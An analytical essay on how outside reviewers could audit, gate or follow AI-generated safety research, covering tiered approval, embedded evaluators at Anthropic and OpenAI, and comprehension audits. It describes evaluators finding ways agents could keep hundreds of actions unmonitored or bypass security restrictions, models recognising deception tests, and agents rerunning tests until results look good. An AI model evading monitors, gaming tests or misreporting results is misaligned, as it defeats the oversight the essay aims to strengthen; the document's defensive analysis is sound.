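Suppose a company has twelve findings that a model behaves honestly, each from a different setting, and would release the model if at least nine are right. No single finding is decision-critical, because the company would still release the model if only that one were wrong, so all twelve could end up in tier 3. If reviewers audit one in nine of the lower-tier results, they have about a 24% chance of examining none of the twelve.

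The risk depends heavily on what the findings share. If each of the twelve findings has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that four or more are wrong is about 0.2%. But if all twelve use the same deception test, and the 5% is the chance that the test doesn't work, they will all be wrong together 5% of the time. If the company had assumed the errors were independent, it would be taking a risk more than 20 times as large as it thought.

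The nuclear rule has a related weakness. An operator compares each change with a safety report that includes earlier changes it made without approval. On a plain reading of the rule, many minimal increases in risk could therefore add up to a large one without any single change needing approval. An AI developer could have the same problem if it judged each relaxation of a monitor against last month's settings. To avoid this, it should also compare the current settings with the last version that reviewers approved in full.

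One remedy is for the team to remove all the findings that rely on the same test, dataset or assumption at once, and check whether the decision still stands. If it didn't, the shared part would go into tier 1. In the example, reviewers would need to examine only the deception test before use, rather than all twelve findings. The team has to rely on its records of what the findings share to choose which groups to remove, because twelve findings can form over 4,000 groups of two or more, too many to try.

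Those records may be incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. They suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from existing work on safety cases. Such a network is a diagram of claims, with probabilities that show how confidence in one claim should affect confidence in the others. If the deception test were included as a separate claim, the diagram would show that doubt about the test affects all twelve findings. It would still omit any connection that nobody had thought to include.

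Reviewers should therefore also examine the combined safety assessment before any decision that the developer can't undo. The Frontier Model Forum describes a holistic review in which assessors follow the reasoning from the evidence to the decision. They look for unstated assumptions, selective use of evidence, and cases where a lack of evidence for a danger is taken as proof of safety. This review can find faulty reasoning from sound results, but it doesn't include running tests, so it would probably miss a mistake in the code. It also takes reviewers' time, so if it took as long as five full reviews, the weekly audit would shrink from 20 results to 15 in the week of a major decision.

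Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the number of results that an assessment needs. An agent would periodically carry out a few new pieces of research to capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would see only the new research and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would measure how much information the new research had preserved. People could then check a few results thoroughly. This is a suggestion for future research, and accurate predictions would show only that the new work agreed with the old, which might be wrong.

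### Errors shared across tiers

A result that looks unimportant can still affect a decision if a higher-tier result depends on it. Suppose an agent writes a program that scores answers as honest or dishonest, and the team puts it in tier 3 because it is only meant for small experiments. Six months later, a tier 1 evaluation uses the program. Reviewers examine the evaluation but may assume that someone has already checked the scoring.

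To prevent this, each component should get the highest tier of any result that relies on it. Many popular tools would then be in tier 1, but reviewers would need to approve each version only once. If 30 results used the scoring program, spending a day reviewing it would be much more useful than spending the day on one of those results.

The audit of lower-tier results also helps protect tier 1. An audit of only 20 results would have about an 85% chance of revealing a flaw shared by 15% of the lower-tier results, and reviewers could then look for the same flaw in results they have already approved.

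This won't work for errors that the reviewers tend to overlook, and Bowkis and colleagues note that human reviewers share biases too. If the same eight people handle both prior approval and the audit, they will miss the same things in both. A second team, or an AI reviewer built on a different model, could recheck one or two approved results each week.

### Pressure to classify downward

Since tier 1 results have to wait for approval, staff will be tempted to understate how important a use is. The simplest defence is to make approval fast, because few people will misdescribe a use to save one day. A fixed list of uses that always need approval, such as releasing weights, also leaves less room for argument.

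A penalty can help if its size reflects the chance of detection. In the running example, 40 random tier checks a week give each misrouted result about a 22% chance of discovery. If misrouting saves two working days, a delay of just over nine working days for each misrouted result discovered would cancel the benefit on average. The delay would also punish honest mistakes, so the review body might give a warning the first time.

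Reviewers can also track how many results are sent for prior approval. If tier 1 normally gets 20 results a week and they arrive independently, only about 1% of weeks should have 10 or fewer. A drop like that may have a good explanation, such as a quiet period between training runs, but reviewers should ask for it and check it against the list of upcoming decisions.

Developers also need a legitimate way to move work into a lower tier. The drug rule lets a company submit a protocol that specifies the tests it will run on a certain type of change and the results it must get. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may qualify for a lower category. An AI developer could likewise get approval for a standard way to test new training data. Then it would only have to give notice before using data that passed. This rewards better testing, but any flaw in the protocol would affect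 everything that passed it, so the protocol belongs in tier 1.

The review body can also revise the tiers as it learns. In 2014, the FDA listed types of manufacturing change that it had found to be generally low-risk, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014). Companies had previously submitted these changes as supplements, but could now describe them in their next annual report instead.

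This takes a lot of evidence. If reviewers who catch 60% of serious errors examine 100 results of one type and find none, they still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5% at 95% confidence, which is about the average for all results in the running example. They would need about 500 reviews without a finding to show that the rate was below 1%.

Regulators may also come under pressure to loosen the rules themselves. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting plant operators use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators could also change some methods without the previously required NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking them. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in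 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

Numerical risk estimates could make the sorting more consistent than judgements about what counts as minimal. But if an AI developer could use its own estimate to keep a result out of tier 1, an error could let a dangerous result avoid review. The developer should therefore have to get its estimation method approved before using it to assign tiers.

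## Reviewing work from inside the developer as it is done

Even with good sorting, prior approval makes the developer wait to use its most important results, and reviewers see most of the work only after it is finished. Concurrent review lets outsiders point out a mistake before anyone has built on it. Several outside groups began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. They have broad access, but the published terms give them no power to stop the developer from using a result.

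### Following one experiment

For the invented training method, a concurrent reviewer would start by reading the agent's plan, and might ask it to train five pairs of small models instead of one. When the agent wrote the code, the reviewer could notice the name scheming_test.py and suggest a neutral one, a change that takes a minute at that stage. During the experiment, the reviewer could see from the logs whether the agent ran the test once or kept repeating it until the number looked good. The reviewer would also ask the staff member in charge what else could explain a fall in deception, and compare the draft report with the runs. The reviewer would raise any remaining concerns with the team before it added the data to the large training run.

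An auditor with complete records could read the same files months later, but a reviewer who follows the work as it is done already knows the project and can question people who still remember their choices. After following the work for weeks, that reviewer should also be better at spotting sabotage than the people in Shenoy and colleagues' study, who had only 90 minutes per record, though the study didn't test this.

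Agents work too fast for anyone to follow every run. In an experiment like the one by Chen and colleagues, an outsider could read the scoring code that all the agents shared and then look at a few runs in detail. Starting with the shared code makes sense when time is limited, because a mistake there affects every method the agents test.

Reviewers also need to know where to look. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors who work inside a developer to get alerts before releases and other approval decisions, and to see planning documents, code repositories and the allocation of computing power. A reviewer with this information could notice that a large training run was about to rely on a small experiment, without depending on the team to mention it.

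### The powers to observe, publish, escalate and stop

An evaluator with the power to *observe* can see the badly named file and tell the team about it. With the power to *publish*, they can also tell people outside the company. With the power to *escalate*, they can take the concern to someone with authority over the team, such as the head of safety, the board or a regulator. With the power to *stop*, they can keep the new data out of the training run until they are satisfied.

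Concurrent review acts as a gate only if the evaluator can stop a run. An evaluator with only the other three powers can see everything and raise objections with everyone, but the developer can still start the run.

The developer will sometimes be right to overrule an objection. Suppose the reviewers in the running example follow 40 results a week, and object to 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. On average, they would raise 1.2 correct objections and 3.8 mistaken ones each week. If every objection stopped work, the developer would face about five stoppages a week, about three quarters of them mistaken.

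As a compromise, a reviewer could place a short hold on the use of a result, lasting up to three working days, during which a senior person outside the project would have to answer the reviewer's objection in writing. The developer could then go ahead, unless the use was in the tier that needs approval. The hold would at least ensure that someone with authority had considered the objection before the developer first used the result.

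### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. It was the first step in his plan to slow the advance of AI models, according to Clubic's French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Six days later, the company named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. The company was still working out many of the details. NDTV reports that in mid-October the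 company described all its evaluator partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

METR has much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic also says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

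Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly criticise those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

In its November assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed. The assessment didn't certify individual safety findings, but this uncertainty is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence early, while they can still ask for another experiment.

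Anthropic's third named evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio is reviewing a published document, as METR did with earlier risk reports, so its work is closer to an audit than to concurrent review. SecureBio also needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being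 monitored, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

Earlier in the year, a single METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported in March. One or two people can therefore find real problems in a few weeks if they have one well-defined system to attack.

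After Amodei's pledge, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws mainly on the announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | People and time | What they will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI must confirm anything learned from employees before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
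| METR | First phase covers one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests and monitors may have missed | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Training runs, to monitor them and help fix unwanted behaviour | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

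According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems. All four firms had yet to report.

Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation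 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions matter a lot for concurrent review, because a reviewer often learns what to look at from a casual remark. An engineer who suspects that a model can recognize a test may mention it over coffee but not in a conversation that the company has to know about. Thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over information they had shared during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other staff may now be more cautious.

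The critics in Boise State Public Radio's coverage were asking for access, but thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Do these arrangements cover AI-generated safety research?

None of the announced projects follows a piece of AI-generated safety research from plan to use. Transluce's comes closest, because it examines alignment evaluations, which are safety results, and agents may have written some of them. OpenAI intends to have Transluce return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to information about how evaluation results affect release decisions. This would help reviewers work out which results are critical to those decisions, which they can't do from the evaluations alone.

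METR's examination of the training run could uncover a flawed result indirectly. If the run used the invented training method, METR might notice that the model still deceived people when it wasn't being tested, and could then trace the problem to the finding that justified the new data. The developer would already have used the finding by then, so this would be a retrospective audit of the result even though METR was following the training run as it happened.

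Under the published terms, none of these assessors can hold back a result, a training run or a release. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which its own executives approve.

### How soon a finding can change a decision

A finding can change a decision as soon as the evaluator tells the right person, long before the public learns of it. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended, and by then OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. They also had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, though they expected more openness in future evaluations.

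Publication rights matter more when the company ignores a finding, since an evaluator who can't stop the work may have only outside pressure to rely on. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR (2026), an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, before METR could publish it. A company with the right to approve publication can delay criticism until after it has made the relevant decision. METR's new terms with Anthropic remove the veto, although the evaluators still have to write up the finding and settle any redactions.

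Apollo's terms could add another delay. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a deception test is unreliable. Apollo can publish the claim once it has checked the test itself or OpenAI has formally confirmed what the employee said. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Meanwhile, the team can keep using the test.

### Comprehension audits

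The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, which test whether people understand what their agents have produced, would be able to stop work. The process has six stages:

1. The auditors spend time inside the company learning its systems and methods, as a new technical employee would.
2. They follow the research, including upcoming decisions and signs that people are paying less attention, such as fewer human comments on code.
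3. They pick a contribution, either at random or because something suggests a problem, and study it without telling the people responsible.
4. They call those people to a meeting at short notice and question them, for up to about 90 minutes. The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or write answers.
5. The auditors grade the contributors' understanding. If the contributors fail, the company pauses development of the contribution and the release or internal use of any system that depends on it, until the contributors show that they have filled the gap. They can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile.
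6. The auditors and a board that oversees them look for patterns across audits and adjust the process.

A missed meeting also puts the contribution on hold. If the same unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends that unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

For every important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions. Between them, the contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

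For the invented method, an auditor might ask what the small models could see during the deception test. If nobody on the team had read the test code, the team would probably fail, and the company would have to pause the project. A team that had read the code but hadn't realised that the file name mattered might pass, because the grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement as a matter for the recommendations, not the grade. The paper makes the same distinction with a fictional team that takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and passes because it understands exactly what it has put off.

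The audits are designed to detect a general loss of understanding. If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Most contributions would go into use without an audit, so the audits would directly stop few individual errors. They might prevent more by giving people a reason to read their agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

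Contributors could cram before the meeting, but the short notice leaves them little time, and the auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. A failed audit must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review, because that would encourage cheating and let managers use engineers as scapegoats.

Bodkin and colleagues reported no real-world experience with comprehension audits when they published the proposal. They said neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluators included testing human understanding, and the November agreements don't mention it either. The proposed pilot at a frontier developer would run for about three months, with two full-time auditors and at least 22 audits. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's, not counting auditor training.

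That comes to about 45 auditor hours per audit. In the running example, where a full review takes eight hours, reviewers could examine five or six results in the same time. A comprehension audit would be a better use of their time only if it changed how whole teams work, and the pilot may not show whether it does. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if auditors found no gaps, the pilot wouldn't show whether the developer's staff understand their work very well or the audit is bad at detecting gaps. The pilot also wouldn't bind the developer to stop anything.

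### Comparing concurrent review with a gate

A concurrent reviewer who persuades the team to fix an error before use keeps the exposure window at zero, as a gate would, without making sound results wait. The benefit depends on how often the team listens. Let *a* be the share of correct objections that the developer acts on before it uses the result. A gate then adds something only for the remaining share, 1 − *a*. Using the same symbols as for the comparison with a full audit, a gate is worth its delay when

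*p* × *d* × (1 − *a*) × (*hL* + *I*) > *cw*.

The table shows how large the irreversible harm *I* has to be if the earlier numbers stay the same: a 5% chance of a serious error, a 60% chance that reviewers notice it, reversible harm of 16 and a loss of 2 from delay.

| Correct objections acted on before use | *I* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| 50% | 117 |
| 75% | 251 |
| 90% | 651 |

These figures assume that concurrent reviewers notice as many errors as reviewers at a gate would, cause no delay, and eventually get the developer to withdraw a result it used despite their objection. Concurrent review is enough for most results if the developer usually listens. But a developer is probably least willing to listen just before a big release, when the irreversible harm may be largest. Reviewers should record *a* separately for results that support major decisions, because an average of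 90% could hide a developer that accepts every small correction and rejects all the expensive ones.

Concurrent review can also shorten the delay a gate causes. Someone who has followed an experiment for weeks might need two working days to approve the finished result, instead of two weeks in a queue. The delay then counts as 0.4 rather than 2, and *I* has to exceed only about 37 for the gate to be worthwhile, even if the developer would have acted on 75% of objections without one.

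The main drawback of concurrent review is that it takes more of reviewers' time. Eight reviewers have 320 hours a week, enough for 40 eight-hour reviews. If following a result from plan to draft takes 12 hours, they can cover only about 27 results. They would then have to catch 90% of serious errors, up from 60%, to find as many as before. Finding slightly fewer errors may still be worthwhile because reviewers would find them earlier. But following minor experiments this closely would be wasteful, so concurrent review, like a gate, needs to sort work by consequence.

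### Small teams

Anthropic's most-used internal platform has about 30,000 agents, or roughly 5,000 for each of the six people on METR's team. Most of those agents aren't doing safety research, and the team has other work besides reading their output. Even if all six spent the whole week on full reviews, at eight hours per review, they could examine only 30 results. That would be 15% of the output in the running example, where the developer is hypothetical and probably much smaller than Anthropic.

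A team this small has to rely on AI to read most of the material, which can introduce errors. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

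Embedded teams will probably do best with a narrow question, such as whether one deception test is valid. The two-person pilot at OpenAI had such a question and found specific flaws that the company could fix. A general mandate to look for problems makes it hard to tell what the team has left unexamined.

### Close colleagues and shared responsibility

An evaluator who sits with the researchers every day will get to know them, and may find it hard to tell a team that three months of its work is worthless. The evaluator also needs the researchers' help to understand the systems, and neither problem can be seen by reading the evaluator's contract.

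The review body could test for this by having a new reviewer re-examine some of the same results. If the new reviewer found many more errors, the body should rotate its embedded staff. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend rotation, and expect about two weeks of onboarding for their pilot. At that rate, a reviewer who changed teams every six months would spend about 8% of their time settling in, which seems acceptable.

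Some evaluators also have financial ties to developers. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also has a say in who joins many of the assessment teams. All of this makes a favourable verdict less convincing, though it doesn't prove that an evaluator will be lenient with a developer.

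Reviewers who give early advice can also end up judging their own work. Suppose an evaluator designs a new deception test for the invented method, and the team adopts it. If the same evaluator later judges the finding, they will be checking their own test and will tend to miss the mistakes they missed the first time. Goodfire's researchers may face this problem, because their job at OpenAI includes both monitoring training and helping to fix what goes wrong.

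A simple precaution is to record every suggestion a reviewer makes and have someone else approve the result. Bodkin and colleagues similarly bar auditors from examining contributions they helped create or supervise. A second reviewer may be hard to find at Anthropic, where METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. This separation protects confidential information, but it also means few people can notice the team's mistakes.

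Staff could also become less careful if they assume that the outside evaluators will catch any serious problem. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. In practice, that requires a named employee to sign off on each important result and answer for it, even if an evaluator saw the work and raised no objection.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking before it hurts the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

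Critics use the same comparison against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He welcomes the access but would treat the findings as those of a pilot. He also wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

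The comparison supports Anthropic on access. Someone inside the company can learn things that a published risk report leaves out, and can ask about them before a decision. Krell is right about numbers, but more staff would not remove the largest difference between METR and bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a public authority that the bank didn't choose and can't dismiss, and that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation and has no such power. More METR staff on the same terms would notice more flawed results, but Anthropic could still use those results.

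Bank examiners also have detailed rules to apply, and can tell a bank, for example, that its capital is below the legal minimum. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If an evaluator thinks a deception test is too weak, there is no agreed minimum standard to cite, so for now the developer's judgement prevails.

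## Whether gating safety research alone puts it behind capabilities research

If outside reviewers gained the power to hold back safety results, a developer could end up with strict rules for safety research and none for capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more. A method that made a model more honest would have to wait for a reviewer, even though one that improved its coding could go straight into the next training run. Each new model would then ship with older safety methods than it could have had. Researchers would also learn that they could speed up a project by not labeling it as safety research.

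Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) argue in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that progress on safeguards should outpace progress on dangerous capabilities, so what matters is the ratio between the two. They also expect companies to neglect safeguards, because companies are racing their rivals and because a model's gains in usefulness are easier to see than reductions in its risk. Gating only safety results would add an obstacle to work that companies already have too little reason to do.

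In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI labour on safety to either outpace or restrain the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Gating safety research makes it harder to outpace the loop, but it could make restraint easier, since executives may be more willing to stop a training run if outsiders have checked the evidence for stopping it.

### Missing the next model

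A 28-day review can delay a safety method by 60 days if it makes the method miss a model release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Suppose a team started developing a safety method on 24 July and finished in 45 days, on 7 September, 15 days before Opus 5.5 came out. If the method then needed a 28-day approval, the developer couldn't use it until 5 October, 13 days after the release. If the next model took another 60 days, the method would reach users on 21 November. A capabilities method that also took 45 days to develop but needed no approval would have been in Opus 5.5.

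The release dates are real, but the method and the approval are invented. The example also favors the team by leaving out the time the developer would need to train with the method and test the outcome. If that took more than 15 days, the method would be too late for Opus 5.5 even without a gate.

If researchers finish methods at random times in a 60-day cycle, a 28-day approval would make 47% of them (28 out of 60) miss a model. Those methods would lose 60 days and the others would lose nothing, so the average loss would be 28 days. A three-day approval would make only 5% miss a model.

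A fixed wait keeps safety methods a constant four weeks behind, but the gap grows if the team has to see how one method works in a released model before developing the next. The team in the example could get a new method into every model without a gate, or about six a year, but with the gate each method takes 73 days and a new one reaches only every second model, or about three a year.

Approval takes up a larger share of the total time when research is faster. It would account for 38% of the 73 days in the example, but 93% of the total for a method that agents found in 48 hours, the longest Chen and colleagues let their agents run. However, a gate applies only to using a method in training or deployment, so the agents could keep improving it on small models while reviewers examined an earlier version.

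A developer might also be able to add a method that was approved late to a model it has already trained. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 do safety training on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model came close to the released version's alignment scores after training on only about 2,400 examples. If a method needs so little training, the developer could perhaps release an updated model soon after approval. But the experiment covered only the ten kinds of misbehaviour that the agents were trying to reduce, so it doesn't show that late training can fix alignment in general.

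No published study appears to have measured how much requiring approval sets safety research back. Such a study would be hard to do now because there is no known outside approval process to examine. Guest and colleagues and Carlsmith argue from incentives, and the figures above are calculated rather than measured.

### Is a false assurance worse than a late improvement?

A gate that delayed some improvements might still be worthwhile if it prevented the misleading safety cases that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. Guest and colleagues add that a false sense of security can lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise take.

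Delaying sound methods and using flawed ones can both reduce safety. Suppose a sound method prevents one unit of harm in each model that includes it. If 95% of methods are sound and approval makes 47% of them miss one model, the delay causes 0.95 × 0.47, or about 0.44, units of harm per method. The reviewers in the running example have a 3% chance of finding a serious error in a given method. Requiring approval is therefore worthwhile if using a flawed method would do more than about 15 units of harm, as much as leaving a sound method out of 15 models. If approval takes three days, the threshold falls to about 1.6 units.

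How much harm a flawed method does depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer adds some useless training data and changes nothing else, it has wasted a little computing power. Citing a fall in deception from 8% to 2% as a reason to switch off a monitor would be far more dangerous. The developer could often use the method at once and wait for approval before relying on the claim that it works.

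This wouldn't be safe for every method. In the invented case, the model learned to recognise tests from the new data, so merely adding that data would have made every later deception test less reliable.

### Holding up the training run

Reviewers could require approval for decisions, such as starting a training run, rather than for each safety result. Capabilities work that fed into the same run would then have to wait too. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs have this effect, although its own executives give the approval.

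If a single 28-day review had covered Opus 5.5 and everything that went into it, the model would have come out on 20 October with both the safety method and the capabilities improvements. Researchers would have gained nothing by relabelling a project, and the people who wanted the model released would have had a reason to help the safety team prepare its evidence.

The drawback is that the developer's main product would be four weeks late, so reviewers would face much more pressure to hurry. Some capabilities work would also go unreviewed. For example, a developer can make an agent more capable by giving it better software tools, without training a new model.

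Developers sometimes delay a release until safety work is ready. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. A safety method can come too late for a model only if the developer releases the model without waiting for it.

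### Treating warnings and reassurances differently

A false warning usually makes a developer more careful than it needs to be, while a false reassurance can lead it to release a dangerous model. The developer could therefore act on warnings without approval, and need it only for results it uses to justify going ahead. For the invented method, the discovery that models could see the name scheming_test.py is a warning, so the team could rename the file and repeat the test that afternoon. The claim that deception fell to 2% is a reassurance, so it would have to wait for approval.

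Reassurances need review partly because small differences in wording can change how strong they are. One version of a paper by Chen and colleagues is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. In that version, the researchers say they didn't test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a reviewer should object if a developer cites the work as evidence that a model would stay honest through a long training run.

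Many results are both a warning and a reassurance. Suppose an agent finds that the current monitor misses 30% of staged sabotage and a new one misses 5%. As under the US drug rule, the developer could add the new monitor immediately but would need approval to switch off the old one.

Reviewers should ask whether the action proposed in response to a result would make the developer more or less careful, rather than rely on the result's tone. A finding that a model refuses too many harmless requests sounds like a warning, but a developer would use it to loosen a safeguard.

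Letting warnings through faster also makes the available evidence look worse than the full set of results. If half of the tests of a monitor went well and half went badly, the developer could act only on the bad results for four weeks. This bias is tolerable if reviews are quick. If reviewers held reassuring results for months, staff might start to discount every warning, with some justification.

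### Using an urgent fix before approval

A developer could use an urgent fix provisionally under a waiver, for example to stop a released model from helping people break into computers. The developer should keep the old safeguards running where possible and should not claim to have solved the problem.

The same approach could have put the 45-day method into Opus 5.5, with the review ending 13 days after release. Reviewers would have a 3% chance of finding a serious error, so the developer would have to withdraw about one provisional method in 33. Withdrawing a method would work only if the model ran on the developer's own servers and the developer had kept a version without the method.

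Provisional use could easily become routine. With a new model every 60 days, a safety team always has a release coming up and can call its method urgent. The exception should depend on whether harm is already happening or the developer has good reason to expect it soon, not on the release calendar.

### Why safety and capabilities are hard to separate

All of this assumes that someone can tell which results are about safety. Guest and colleagues give several examples of methods that improve both safety and capabilities. Developers train models on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make them refuse harmful requests. The same method also makes models better at summarising text. Researchers proposed debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, as a way to teach AI complex human goals. In the same paper,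 they described how debate can improve accuracy at classifying images.

Capabilities researchers can borrow insights from safety research, not only methods. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to detect deception. A group that enabled models to handle longer inputs wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research.

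The same technique can make a model safer or less safe. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it harmless. A tester with access to the early version reported that it would help with any request, however awful, and once suggested assassinating particular leaders in AI. The first round of training made the model better at following instructions and easier to misuse.

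Chen and colleagues' list of misbehaviours includes hallucination, where a model makes claims that its source doesn't support. Customers also want developers to fix this. A team could truthfully call training data for reducing hallucination either "honesty training", and wait 28 days, or "accuracy training", and get it into the next model.

Guest and colleagues worry about the opposite temptation, which is to describe capabilities projects as safety research to get funding from governments and foundations. They suggest that applicants explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and that outside experts scrutinise the explanation.

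A gate can avoid most of these arguments if it depends on how the developer uses a result. The team wouldn't need approval to use the hallucination data to improve its product. If a safety case then cited the lower hallucination rate as a reason to trust the model with medical records, that claim would need approval, whichever team produced it.

### Slower feedback for alignment research

Safety research may lag behind capabilities research even without gating, because alignment researchers lack the quick, safe feedback that capabilities teams get. Guest and colleagues add that large-scale risks may depend on rare events that researchers can't reproduce during development. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that even revenue can serve as an objective measure of capabilities.

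*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that if developers can safely get feedback on capabilities but not on alignment, and this continues as AI improves itself, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle. The post also cautions that there is no common unit for progress in the two fields, so it is imprecise to say that one is moving "as fast as" the other. The same caution applies to the 28-day example.

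Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the essay the reader commented on. He argues that people can check some alignment research well with experiments or formal methods, and that they could automate a huge amount of that work first and use it to help with the rest. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on problems that can be checked this way.

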